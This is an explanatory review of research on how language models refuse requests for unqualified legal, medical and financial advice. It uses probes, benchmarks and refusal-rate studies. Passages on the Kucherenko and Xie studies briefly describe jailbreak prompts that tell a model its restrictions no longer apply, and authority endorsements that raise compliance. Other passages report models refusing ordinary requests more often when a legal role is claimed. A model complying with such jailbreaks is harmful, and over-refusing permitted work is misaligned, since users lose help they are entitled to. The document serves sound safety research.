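# Teaching a language model to refuse in harm categories it barely represents as distinct

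## Topic, harm and policy: what the model would have to tell apart

Companies that turn a large language model into a chat assistant also train it to decline some requests, which researchers call refusal. Most research on refusal concerns requests that nearly anyone would recognise as dangerous, such as asking for help building a bomb. Developers sometimes also want a model to refuse requests that look ordinary and are forbidden only by a written rule. The standard example is professional advice. A tenant who asks a chatbot whether to appeal an eviction is doing nothing wrong, but a developer may decide that the answer should come from a lawyer.

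A policy boundary is a line that a written rule draws, regardless of how safe or dangerous a request looks. For professional advice, the boundary separates general information from unqualified advice, meaning tailored legal, medical or financial advice with no qualified professional involved. A model can encode extensive legal and medical information and still have no internal representation of that boundary. The changes developers would have to make to add one depend on what the model already distinguishes.

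### From text predictor to chat model

Developers build a chat model in stages. During pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions. The result is a base model, which can continue a court filing or a recipe but is not yet trained to act as an assistant. It may well follow a question with more questions.

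Further training produces an instruction-tuned model, which follows instructions and usually refuses some of them. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a test of what models refuse, divides this training into instruction tuning, which trains the model on example requests with good answers, and preference optimisation, which then pushes it towards the answers that raters prefer. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) treats safety training as a separate stage after instruction tuning, and so distinguishes three versions of a model. Its "base" model has already had instruction tuning, which matters when comparing claims about what base models contain.

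### Activations and directions

A model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes the list through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

An activation of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space, an arrow, which researchers take to stand for a concept: the further a prompt's activation lies along the arrow, the more of the concept the prompt is supposed to contain. The usual way to find one is to take two groups of prompts, average the activations in each group, and subtract. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, do this with activations from the last token of the user's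 message, by which point the model has processed the whole request. At layer $l$,

$$v^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{+}|}\sum_{p \in D_{+}} x^{(l)}(p) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{-}|}\sum_{p \in D_{-}} x^{(l)}(p)$$

where $D_{+}$ is the group of prompts with the property of interest, $D_{-}$ is the group without it, and $x^{(l)}(p)$ is the activation for prompt $p$. This is the difference of means.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, the first rising with how harmful the prompt is and the second with how much it is about law. (The numbers in real activations aren't labeled this way.) Two harmful prompts about law are at (4, 5) and (6, 3), so their average is (5, 4). Two harmless prompts about law are at (1, 3) and (3, 5), so their average is (2, 4). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 0), which lies entirely along the harm axis because both groups have the same average legal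 content.

If we replace the harmless legal prompts with harmless prompts about cooking, at (1, 0) and (3, 2), their average is (2, 1) and the difference becomes (3, 3). We score a new prompt on this direction by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A harmless legal question at (2, 5) scores 6 + 15 = 21, while a harmful cooking question at (5, 0) scores 15, so the supposed harm direction ranks the harmless question above the harmful one. The arithmetic is correct with either comparison group, but the choice of group changes the direction, and most of the trouble in studying a policy boundary comes from that choice.

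### Three requests about an eviction

A model might represent a request's topic, its harmfulness, and which side of a policy boundary it falls on. Requests on the same topic can easily differ in harmfulness. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, says that a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre should get the number, but a user who wants help building that bomb and asks for the same volume in order to buy enough explosive should get a refusal.

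Harm and policy are harder to distinguish, partly because models seldom mention policy when they refuse. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted the reasons that 16 models gave for refusing harmful requests. The models cited the harm, illegality or impropriety of the act in 70% of refusals, and their own rules in 6%. This suggests that developers have mostly used the language of harm when training models to refuse, though a model's stated reasons are weak evidence of what happens inside it.

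Three requests illustrate the distinction. In request A, a user asks for the usual deadline to appeal an eviction. In request B, the user supplies their own court papers and asks whether to appeal and what to file. Request C is the same as B, except that the sender is a lawyer who will review the answer before anyone relies on it.

| Request | Topic | Harmful intent | Tailored | Professional involved | Under a rule against unqualified advice |
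| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Eviction appeals | No | No | No | Allowed |
| B | Eviction appeals | No | Yes | No | Disallowed |
| C | Eviction appeals | No | Yes | Yes | Allowed |

A wrong answer to B could lead to the tenant losing their home, and the rule guards against that harm. The harm would come from the model's error, not from anything the tenant wants to do. A model that tracked only the topic would treat all three requests alike. A model that tracked whether a request called for tailored advice would separate A from B but wrongly refuse the lawyer.

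A model that represented both tailoring and professional involvement could get all three right without much new machinery. If each fact is written as 1 or 0, A is (0, 0), B is (1, 0) and C is (1, 1). Subtracting the second number from the first gives 0, 1 and 0, so the single direction (1, −1) picks out B. Whether any model represents the two facts this way is an empirical question. If a model barely represents who is asking, the average activations for many B-type and C-type requests will nearly coincide, say at (2.1, 4) and (2.0, 4). The difference of means is then (0.1, 0), which could be due to chance. Researchers often rescale directions to length one, which turns this one into (1, 0) and hides how small the difference was.

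Real rules draw the line in different places. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, customers may not build or offer AI tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, from Bloomberg Government, quotes an earlier wording that prohibited the "provision" of such advice and was not limited to tools for others. Request B looks like a violation of the earlier rule. Under the current rule, a company that runs an eviction-advice bot for tenants is offering a tool to others, but a tenant who types B into ChatGPT is not. The text of the request could be the same in both settings. If nothing in the model's input mentions the setting, the model's activations cannot represent the difference, and training on prompts cannot produce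 a model that follows a rule that depends on it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also considers the audience. Its *Usage policy update* limits the extra safeguards for legal and financial uses to outputs that consumers see, and exempts dealings between businesses. Under an older policy, Anthropic required a qualified professional in the field to review such content before it reached consumers, which is close to the situation in request C.

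Another rule in the *Model Spec* concerns the answer more than the request. OpenAI wants the model to give information with a short disclaimer, but not the definitive advice that a licensed professional should give. If a user gets dizzy on standing up, the model can explain that orthostatic hypotension (a sudden drop in blood pressure on standing) is the typical cause, but it breaks the rule if it says "You have orthostatic hypotension." It also breaks the rule if it simply refuses to discuss whether to buy a particular share, so a model that learned to refuse every request like B would violate this version of the policy. OpenAI ranks the rule at "Developer" level, below the "Root" level of its rules on self-harm and violent extremism.

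Rewriting a policy does not by itself retrain a model. When OpenAI consolidated its usage policies in October 2025, rumours spread that ChatGPT had stopped giving medical and legal help, but The Decoder's article *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reported that it had not.

### What the benchmarks call it

Researchers who study this category usually take it from an existing taxonomy instead of writing their own policy, and the taxonomies differ on what belongs in it.

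Xie and colleagues collected 440 requests, ten for each of 44 categories. The last five categories make up a domain called "Potentially Unqualified Advice": medical, financial and legal advice, governance decisions, and the operation of dangerous machinery. They describe these requests as not inherently offensive, but some developers flag them because models lack the qualifications and a user who follows bad advice may lose health or money. Xie and colleagues expect users of the benchmark to disagree about this domain, since some will find legal advice from a model acceptable.

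Their sample requests fit the description unevenly. One asks how to bring down high blood pressure quickly, and another asks for help drafting a lease on a house in New Jersey, both everyday requests for a doctor or a lawyer. The governance sample, however, asks for a strategy for spying on allied nations, and the machinery sample asks how to secretly bypass the safety interlocks on a milling machine. The instructions to the people who collected the prompts may explain some of this, because they called for "a clear unsafe intention", and it is hard to see how a request for a lease could show one.

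Llama Guard 3 is a classifier that Meta trained to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. According to the model card for Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the sixth of its 14 categories, "Specialized Advice", covers responses that contain "specialized financial, medical, or legal advice" or present dangerous activities or objects as safe. A response falls under the categories for violent and non-violent crime if it enables, encourages or endorses the crime, whereas it only has to contain specialised advice to fall under this one. The definition has no clause about who is asking, so, read literally, it gives the same answer the same label whether B or C receives it. NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b* page lists the category under the same name for the classifier's successor.

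CatQA, which Bhardwaj and colleagues built from uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, has 550 questions in 11 categories. One category is "Tailored Financial Advice", with subcategories for personal investment, retirement planning, tax planning, real estate and debt. These names fit the idea of unqualified advice well, but the published sample questions are about exploiting tax loopholes, using weak regulation to profit from naked short selling, and manipulating a credit report. Manipulating a credit report would be unacceptable even if a licensed adviser were involved.

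Park and colleagues keep CatQA's categories but write matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Their representative pair for financial advice contrasts a plan to move "my whole savings" into one meme stock with an overview of why diversification reduces risk. The first prompt is both more reckless and about the user's own money, so a direction from pairs like this one could track recklessness, tailoring to the user, or both. It could hardly track the absence of a professional, since neither prompt mentions one.

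SORRY-Bench and CatQA contain only requests that their makers consider unsafe, so anyone comparing B with C has to write the C requests.

### Why a base model might lack the category

Pretraining gives a plausible reason to expect trouble with this boundary in particular, because it teaches a model whatever helps predict the next token. Topic helps a great deal, since a text about evictions will keep using the vocabulary of evictions. Harm probably helps too, since writing about murder or fraud tends to mention police, victims, trials and condemnation, and a model that represents what these passages share will predict them better. Unqualified advice is less distinctive in text. Forums are full of unlicensed people telling strangers how to handle a landlord or a rash, and the text around them reads much like the text around any other advice. A request for a lease and a question about blood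 pressure also have little in common as writing. They are grouped together because of licensing rules and a developer's worry about liability, which seldom affect the next word.

There are reasons to doubt this hypothesis. Phrases such as "this is not legal advice" and "ask your doctor" occur in all the fields concerned and could give a model a shared cue. Statutes and professional codes also discuss unlicensed practice at length. Recent pretraining data may include chatbot transcripts and the developers' own policies, so a new base model could already have been trained on text that uses the benchmark's name for the category.

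Refusal rates do not establish whether the hypothesis is true. Li and colleagues found that models failed to comply with 47% of requests for specialised advice, against 95% for violent crimes, but the models were instruction-tuned, so the gap could equally mean that developers never asked for more refusals. Meta warns that the pretraining data may limit how well Llama Guard 3 covers its policy, which is compatible with the hypothesis. A better test would examine the activations of base models. If the hypothesis holds, these should separate law from medicine easily but B from C badly, and any difference between B and C in legal prompts should not carry over to medical ones.

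Suppose a developer trains a model until it refuses B and still answers A and C. The training may have strengthened a distinction that the base model represented only weakly, connected an existing distinction to refusal, or created one that was missing. All three can produce the same refusals on a test set, so telling them apart requires comparing the model's internals before and after training.

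## How often models refuse requests for professional advice

Models often give unqualified advice, which is one reason to suspect that they lack a concept of it. Refusal rates are the easiest evidence to collect, since a researcher needs only a list of requests and a way to classify the answers. Published rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the requests and the definition of a refusal.

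### Sixteen models and ten prompts

Li and colleagues found a 47% non-compliance rate for specialised advice, the lowest of their 14 categories. Four of the 16 models they tested are repeats of another model in the set with reasoning switched on, so that it works through the problem in writing before it answers.

The researchers chose prompts by running SORRY-Bench and a large collection of real chatbot conversations through Llama Guard 3 and keeping only those the classifier labelled unsafe. They then sampled 200 prompts, with at least ten per category. All ten prompts for specialised advice came from SORRY-Bench. Another model, GPT-5.5, judged whether each response fulfilled the request fully, partly or not at all. It agreed with human labels on 95 of 100 test responses.

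The table shows the percentage of responses that did not deliver the requested output, for the 12 models in their standard mode.

| Model | Specialised advice | Violent crimes | All 14 categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 100 | 79 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 100 | 89 |
| GPT-5.3 | 50 | 100 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60 | 100 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 100 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60 | 100 | 88 |
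| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 92 | 61 |
| Grok 4.20 | 40 | 92 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 100 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 85 | 77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30 | 92 | 68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30 | 85 | 64 |

Each model's refusal rate for specialised advice is based on ten prompts, so Claude's 60% and GPT-5's 50% differ by only one response. GPT-4o refused two of the ten, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56%. Pooling the models gives 160 responses, but all are to the same ten prompts, so a different set of ten could have produced a noticeably different average.

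The filter probably pushed the rates up. Llama Guard 3 labelled 87 of SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts safe, and these probably include everyday requests for advice. If so, the ten that remained are more alarming than a typical request, and 47% overstates how often these models would refuse someone like the tenant with the eviction. Some of the ten may not concern law, medicine or money at all, because Llama Guard's category also covers dangerous activities. The filter might also explain why the two Llama models had the highest rates, since Meta trained the classifier and both models and may have defined the category similarly for all three.

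Some models refused another category less often than specialised advice. Claude Opus 4.6 declined 60% of the prompts for specialised advice but 50% of those about indiscriminate weapons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 17% of the prompts about defamation. Claude's lower refusal rate for weapons probably doesn't mean that it has a poorer concept of weapons than of unqualified advice.

The average refusal rate was already low in 2024, when Xie and colleagues ran 56 models on SORRY-Bench. Most of the models usually complied with requests for legal advice, whereas average compliance was 9% to 11% for harassment, sexual crimes and crimes involving children. Gemini-1.5-Flash was the exception, refusing every prompt in all five categories of potentially unqualified advice. A model that refused to discuss law or medicine at all would have got the same score, so this result doesn't show that Gemini-1.5-Flash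 could find the policy boundary.

Low refusal rates also influence which categories researchers study. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for the internal features that cause two small models to refuse. They kept only the seven of CatQA's 11 categories with refusal rates above 80%, which left out tailored financial advice. They said the models did not consistently judge the other categories to be harmful. This is a sensible way to study refusal, but their category-level results come from subjects like fraud and child abuse, which the models already refused reliably. It also assumes that a model that seldom refuses a category doesn't judge it harmful, which a refusal rate can't establish.

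### What counts as a refusal

In request B, the tenant supplies court papers and asks whether to appeal. Suppose a model responds with an explanation of how appeals work and a suggestion to see a lawyer. Li and colleagues would count this as non-compliance, because their judge considers only whether the user got the specific output requested. Xie and colleagues would probably count it as a refusal too, since it does not directly resolve the request. If the model recommended an appeal, they would count that as compliance even if the response opened with an apology and a statement that it could not help.

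A narrower definition of refusal would count a general explanation as an answer. The HealMed Research Team's *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, counts a refusal only when a model explicitly declines and gives no substantive information. Four commercial models each produced 400 responses per language to open-ended questions. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time, GPT-5.4 0.06% and o4-mini 0.03%, and Gemini-3-Flash never refused.

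GPT-4o refused none of the questions in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2% (eight responses) in Zulu. These numbers are small, and the HealMed team warns that differences in refusal may reflect providers' policies as well as the models. But a stricter medical policy for Zulu seems unlikely, so some of these refusals probably come from the model's weaker command of the language.

Benchmark questions also differ from what patients ask. For HealMed's open-ended questions, a judge model compares each response with an expert-verified reference answer, which favours questions whose answers can be written in advance. A patient might instead list their blood pressure readings and medications and ask whether to double a dose. A general question about treating high blood pressure is closer to request A, the tenant's question about the usual deadline, which a rule against unqualified advice allows. Even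 a developer with a strict policy would want a refusal rate near zero on such general questions.

Models can also answer with a warning, which none of these counts includes as a refusal. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) examined medical disclaimers in the output of models that answer health questions and interpret medical images. According to Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*, the disclaimers became significantly less common between 2022 and 2025 and are now rare. Sharma and colleagues worry that users will think the answers are more authoritative than they are.

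### What developers ask for in writing

OpenAI's usage policies are weak evidence of how it trains its models, because a company can forbid its customers to do something without training its model to refuse it. A copy of the policy page printed on October 3, 2025 already contained the clause on advice that requires a licence, almost four weeks before the update that set off rumours of a ban.

Other accounts of that episode also suggest that OpenAI never meant the model to stop answering. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* noted that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a source of medical advice when it released GPT-5. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, an alert from the law firm Baker Donelson, advised organisations that users could still ask for legal, medical and financial advice, and described the revisions as essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg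 Government gave a similar account of OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's disclaimers about legal advice.

OpenAI later narrowed the licence clause to tools for others, though its changelog doesn't date the change. The current version also bars customers from stating or implying that the AI holds professional credentials, and from automating high-stakes legal, medical or financial actions without human review. An eviction bot that called itself an attorney would break the credentials rule even if it gave only the deadline in request A, and one that filed the tenant's appeal without human review would break the automation rule, however good the filing was. A model could learn from the conversation to avoid calling itself an attorney, but the conversation doesn't show whether a person will check a filing unless someone says so.

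Google's stated approach for search relies on warnings. In *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory quotes the company's promise to tell people in these summaries, which appear above search results, when it is important to seek expert advice, but argues that Google plays the warnings down. Anthropic's extra safeguards for legal and financial uses apply only to outputs that consumers see. None of these rules requires a model to refuse legal or medical questions outright, so a developer could follow its own policy and still have a refusal rate close to zero.

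### Permission that the request does not contain

A change in the law can change which answers are allowed, even when the user's message stays the same. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that in October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

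The legal basis is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The other parties are the state's licensing division and Magic Health, Inc. and its subsidiary, doing business as Nolla Health. The agreement relaxes state rules for this provider for twelve months, and only for the services in the company's proposal. It includes a disclaimer that the state is not endorsing the product.

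During those twelve months, Nolla's system is allowed to grant a patient's request to "please prescribe something for my acne", but another company's chatbot could receive the same message without that permission. The physician's role also changes within the pilot. A physician approves the 50th patient's prescription in advance but may never look at the 5,000th patient's. Patients' messages don't include these facts, so Nolla would have to supply them in the prompt or enforce the limits in other software. OpenAI's policy creates the same problem on a smaller scale, because the company can grant exceptions for only one partner and one approved use.

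A model may refuse more often when a prompt mentions a professional. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four models small enough for a court or law firm to run on its own computers. It used 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, 200 from each of five categories such as violence and illegal activity. Each prompt appeared in four versions: on its own, after a claim to be a defence lawyer, after a claim to be counsel working for a national supreme court, and after a jailbreak, a message telling the model that its usual restrictions no longer applied.

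Both legal claims increased refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus 8B. On the 200 English prompts about sexual subjects, for example, the lawyer's introduction raised Apertus's refusals from 4 to 34. Without an introduction, Qwen 3 8B refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts, and the claims barely changed that number. The supreme court introduction raised Apertus's refusals from 14 to 250 out of 1,000 in French, but only from 19 to 31 in German. Llama's refusals roughly tripled in both languages. On 30 real legal documents in English, Llama's refusals rose from 3 to 16.

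A developer who wants a model to answer request C, where a lawyer will review the advice for the tenant, needs a professional's involvement to make refusal less likely. These results suggest it may not, but they don't show that the models would refuse C. The prompts were not requests for legal advice, and there was no neutral introduction for comparison, so words like "official case" may have made a prompt look more like one about crime. The researchers also detected refusals by keyword, which misses indirect ones. Appeals to authority can also have the opposite effect. When Xie and colleagues added an authority's endorsement to harmful requests, all eight models they tested complied more often.

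### From a low refusal rate to a weak concept

A simple model from signal detection theory, the study of how people and machines make yes-or-no decisions from noisy evidence, shows what a refusal rate leaves open. Suppose a chat model gives each request a score for how much it resembles unqualified advice, and refuses when the score exceeds a threshold $t$. Scores for allowed requests like A are spread around 0, and scores for disallowed requests like B are spread around $d$. Both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The gap $d$ measures how well the model separates the two kinds of request, and the developer's training sets the threshold. Then

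$$P(\text{refuse} \mid B) = 1 - \Phi(t - d), \qquad P(\text{refuse} \mid A) = 1 - \Phi(t)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$.

If the model refuses 47% of B-type requests, then $t - d$ is about 0.075, but $d$ could be anything. With $d = 0.1$, the model barely separates B-type requests from allowed ones and refuses 43% of the allowed ones. With $d = 3$, it separates them almost perfectly and refuses about 0.1% of the allowed ones. Li and colleagues and Xie and colleagues tested only prompts that a benchmark's makers or a classifier had labeled unsafe, so their results give the refusal rate for B-type requests but not for allowed ones.

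Testing matched pairs of A and B would help if the model refused some of them. With $d = 3$ and $t = 8$, the model refuses almost nothing, and its answers look just like those of a model with $d = 0$ and the same threshold. The main objection to inferring a weak concept from a low refusal rate is that a developer that had decided to allow professional advice would have good reason to set a high threshold.

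Changes between model versions support the objection. Xie and colleagues found that most earlier versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rejected most requests for advice on adult content, while GPT-4o mostly answered them but still refused every request for explicit sexual content. They connect this to the May 2024 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which permitted discussion of adult topics but not erotica. A weaker concept of adult content is an unlikely explanation, since GPT-4o still treated advice and explicit content differently. Among other developers' models, overall compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 12% to 35% between the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and fell from 33% to 7% between Gemini Pro and Gemini 1.5.

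Phrasing can change just as much. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and that by early 2026 the rate was between 0% and 4%. The newer models surely still represent what an apology is. The decline in medical disclaimers could also reflect a change in phrasing, though comparing different models can't establish the cause.

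This evidence makes policy a plausible explanation for the low refusal rates, but doesn't show that it is the right one for professional advice. If a developer trained a model equally hard to refuse requests for unqualified advice and requests about violent crime, and the model still refused 47% of the former and 95% of the latter, that would be strong evidence against the policy explanation. None of these studies reports how much training each category received. Both explanations could also be true, since a developer might drop a rule because its models applied it erratically.

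Behaviour can be better evidence that a distinction exists than that it is missing. If a model refused B and answered C across many wordings in law, medicine and finance, its activations would have to differ between the two. That difference could still reflect a shallow cue, such as the word "attorney", so a good test would also include lawyers who describe their role in other ways and tenants who mention an attorney they can't afford.

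If a model answers every request, a researcher could put the written rule in the prompt and ask the model to sort requests by it. Sorting them correctly would show that the model can apply the distinction when given the rule, but not that it draws the distinction while answering an ordinary user. To estimate $d$ in such a model, researchers have to look for the distinction in its activations.

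## What probes find, and what they mistake for a concept

A model that answers both A, the tenant's general question, and B, the request for tailored advice, may still represent them differently. To find out, researchers can keep the model's weights fixed and train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. If the probe can distinguish two kinds of request, the activations must differ in some way, but the difference may be unrelated to the concept the researchers had in mind.

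### How a probe works

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and an offset, and converts the total into a probability:

$$f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is the offset. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a large positive total gives a probability near 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels on a set of example prompts. The weights form a direction in activation space, which does not always match the difference of means.

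With 4,096 weights, a probe can fit almost any labels on a few dozen prompts, even random ones. Researchers therefore test it on prompts it wasn't trained on. They often report accuracy, the share of prompts the probe classifies correctly, but accuracy depends on where they set the threshold between the two classes.

AUROC avoids that choice. It is the chance that a random disallowed prompt scores higher than a random allowed one. If two disallowed prompts score 4 and 2, and two allowed prompts score 3 and 1, the disallowed prompt scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

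AUROC also provides an estimate of $d$, the gap between allowed and disallowed requests in the signal detection model. Under that model's assumptions,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

A gap of 0.1 gives an AUROC of 0.53, and a gap of 3 gives 0.98. This measurement works even for a model that never refuses, but it captures the gap only along the direction the probe learned, which depends on the training prompts.

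A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how badly a probe can fail. A developer wants to detect unqualified legal advice and trains a probe to distinguish requests for legal advice from requests for cooking advice. Every request is tailored to the user, including the cooking ones, which ask things like what to make with last night's leftovers. Suppose the first number in each activation measures legal vocabulary and is 5 for legal requests and 0 for cooking requests, while the second measures tailoring and is always 1. The probe learns to subtract 3 from the first number. It scores 100% on held-out legal and cooking requests.

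The developer then tries the probe on requests like A and B. Both kinds have a 5 for legal vocabulary, so both get a total of 2 and a probability of 0.88. The probe labels all of them disallowed, which is right for every B and wrong for every A, so its accuracy falls to 50%. The model in this example represents tailoring well, but the probe doesn't use it because tailoring was the same in both training groups.

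### Tax planning against general instructions

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for each of CatQA's 55 subcategories. One subcategory is tax planning, under tailored financial advice. Each probe learned to separate ten CatQA questions from ten prompts in Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions.

The probes' mean test accuracy was 0.90, but the tests were small. Shah and colleagues held out a tenth of the data, which is two of 20 prompts if they split it by prompt. They trained on the activations at every token, so if they split the data by token instead, parts of the same prompt could have ended up in both the training and test sets.

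In a harder test, the researchers combined the 55 probes into one classifier that used the highest probe score. They ran it on 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and 100 school maths problems. Mean accuracy fell to 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing, which is poor given how little maths problems resemble harmful requests. The classifier correctly classified most of the maths problems as safe, but in the early and late layers it missed many of the harmful requests.

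Even a perfect score on tax planning would not have isolated harm. The ten CatQA questions differ from the ten Alpaca prompts in at least three ways at once:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{topic}} + \Delta_{\text{style}} + \Delta_{\text{harm}}$$

CatQA's tax questions are about taxes, they share CatQA's way of phrasing questions, and CatQA's makers consider them harmful. A probe can use any mixture of these features. To keep it from relying on the first two, the comparison group would need to contain harmless tax questions in CatQA's style, such as one about which records a self-employed person has to keep. The matched pairs that Park and colleagues wrote for CatQA's categories come closer to this.

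Shah and colleagues also used 300 prompts from a dataset of toxic text to find the words that scored highest on five of the probes. The top ten for tax planning included "effective", "warned", "medicines" and "employers" in one layer, and "freshly" and "hacked" in another. No word in either list is specifically about tax, although a dataset of toxic text may contain few that are. The weapons and data theft probes shared most of their top words, including "Halifax" and "Fairfield".

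The 55 probes pointed in nearly the same direction. Shah and colleagues stacked the lists of weights and calculated $K$, the number of perpendicular directions they needed to account for 95% of the total squared length. This is the smallest $K$ for which

$$\frac{s_1^2 + \dots + s_K^2}{s_1^2 + \dots + s_{55}^2} \geq 0.95$$

Each $s_k$ measures how much of the stack lies along one direction, and the values are ordered from largest to smallest. $K$ was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. They concluded that harmfulness takes up very few dimensions in the model.

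The result may have a less interesting explanation. All the probes compared CatQA questions with Alpaca prompts, so any general difference between the two collections would push all 55 lists of weights in the same direction. $K$ can also be 1 even if each category has its own signal. Suppose each list has a shared part of length 5 and a part of length 1 that is unique to its category and perpendicular to everything else. The largest direction then accounts for (55 × 25 + 1) / (55 × 26), or 96%, of the total squared length, and $K$ is still 1. To find out whether tax planning has its own harm signal, researchers would first have to remove the shared part.

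### Full stops, phrasing and alarming words

The differences between two collections of prompts can be trivial. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) compared Alpaca with AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions. Every AdvBench prompt ended in a punctuation mark, and almost no Alpaca prompt did. A classifier that used only the final punctuation separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99.

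Most confounds are harder to remove than a full stop. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on several pairs of harmful and harmless datasets and reached over 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same pairs. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, usually exceeded 95% on the same data without using the language model.

Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4o to replace the harmful parts of each prompt while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detected harm should have labelled the new prompts harmless. On AdvBench, a probe for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did so only 21% of the time. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, the figure rose to 96%, which suggests that the probe had learned the phrasing of the harmful datasets. Some of the new prompts were odd because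 the researchers had asked for substitutes that sounded like the original words, and the probes may have reacted to that. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

Wang and colleagues trained probes on one harmful dataset and tested them on others, and accuracy on HarmBench fell to 29% in one case and 0% in another. These figures are less conclusive than they look because the test sets contained only harmful prompts, so accuracy was the share that scored above the threshold. If every score in a new dataset is a little lower, accuracy can fall to zero even though harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones. Llorente-Saguer measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, and directions learned from AdvBench and Alpaca still reached 0.96 when HarmBench supplied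 the harmful prompts. The two studies used different models and ways of reading the activations, so the threshold may not explain all of the difference.

Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, then fitted a direction to them in each of 12 small models: four base models, their four instruction-tuned versions, and four versions that other developers had altered to stop them refusing. The mean AUROC was 0.982, and the lowest was 0.970, for the base version of Gemma 3. Harmful and harmless requests evidently differ in the activations even without instruction tuning.

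It is less clear how much of the difference was harm. Llorente-Saguer included XSTest's safe prompts among the tests, and the AUROC stayed at 0.975 or higher, so alarming words alone can't explain the result. But AdvBench consists of instructions and the XSTest prompts are mostly questions, and a probe could also use that difference in phrasing. The problem would probably be worse for professional advice, because the harm signal that Llorente-Saguer's probes may have found would be weak or missing in requests like B, while differences in phrasing would remain.

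A classifier with a high AUROC can also miss most harmful prompts when its false-alarm rate is kept low. Google's ShieldGemma, a safety classifier that Llorente-Saguer tested for comparison, had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless ones. A developer who wanted to refuse only disallowed requests would need a very low false-alarm rate, because ordinary questions about law or health are likely to be far more common.

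### Seven kinds of harm over the course of training

A model with random weights has no concepts, which makes it a good control for a probe. OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, allows this comparison because its developers published checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from throughout training. Researchers followed seven harm categories through 39 checkpoints, from the start of pretraining to the final instruction-tuned model. The categories were discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence, but not professional advice.

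For each category and checkpoint, the researchers took 1,000 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset and 1,000 Alpaca prompts, and calculated the difference between the mean activations of the two sets at layer 15. They used this direction as a probe on about 150 new prompts of each kind. Near initialisation, before the model had learned anything useful, the probe's AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher.

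This is possible because a network with random weights still gives each token its own list of numbers. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random lists are nearly perpendicular, so a linear probe can easily detect which words a prompt contains. If "kill" is common in one dataset and rare in the other, the probe can separate the datasets using that word alone.

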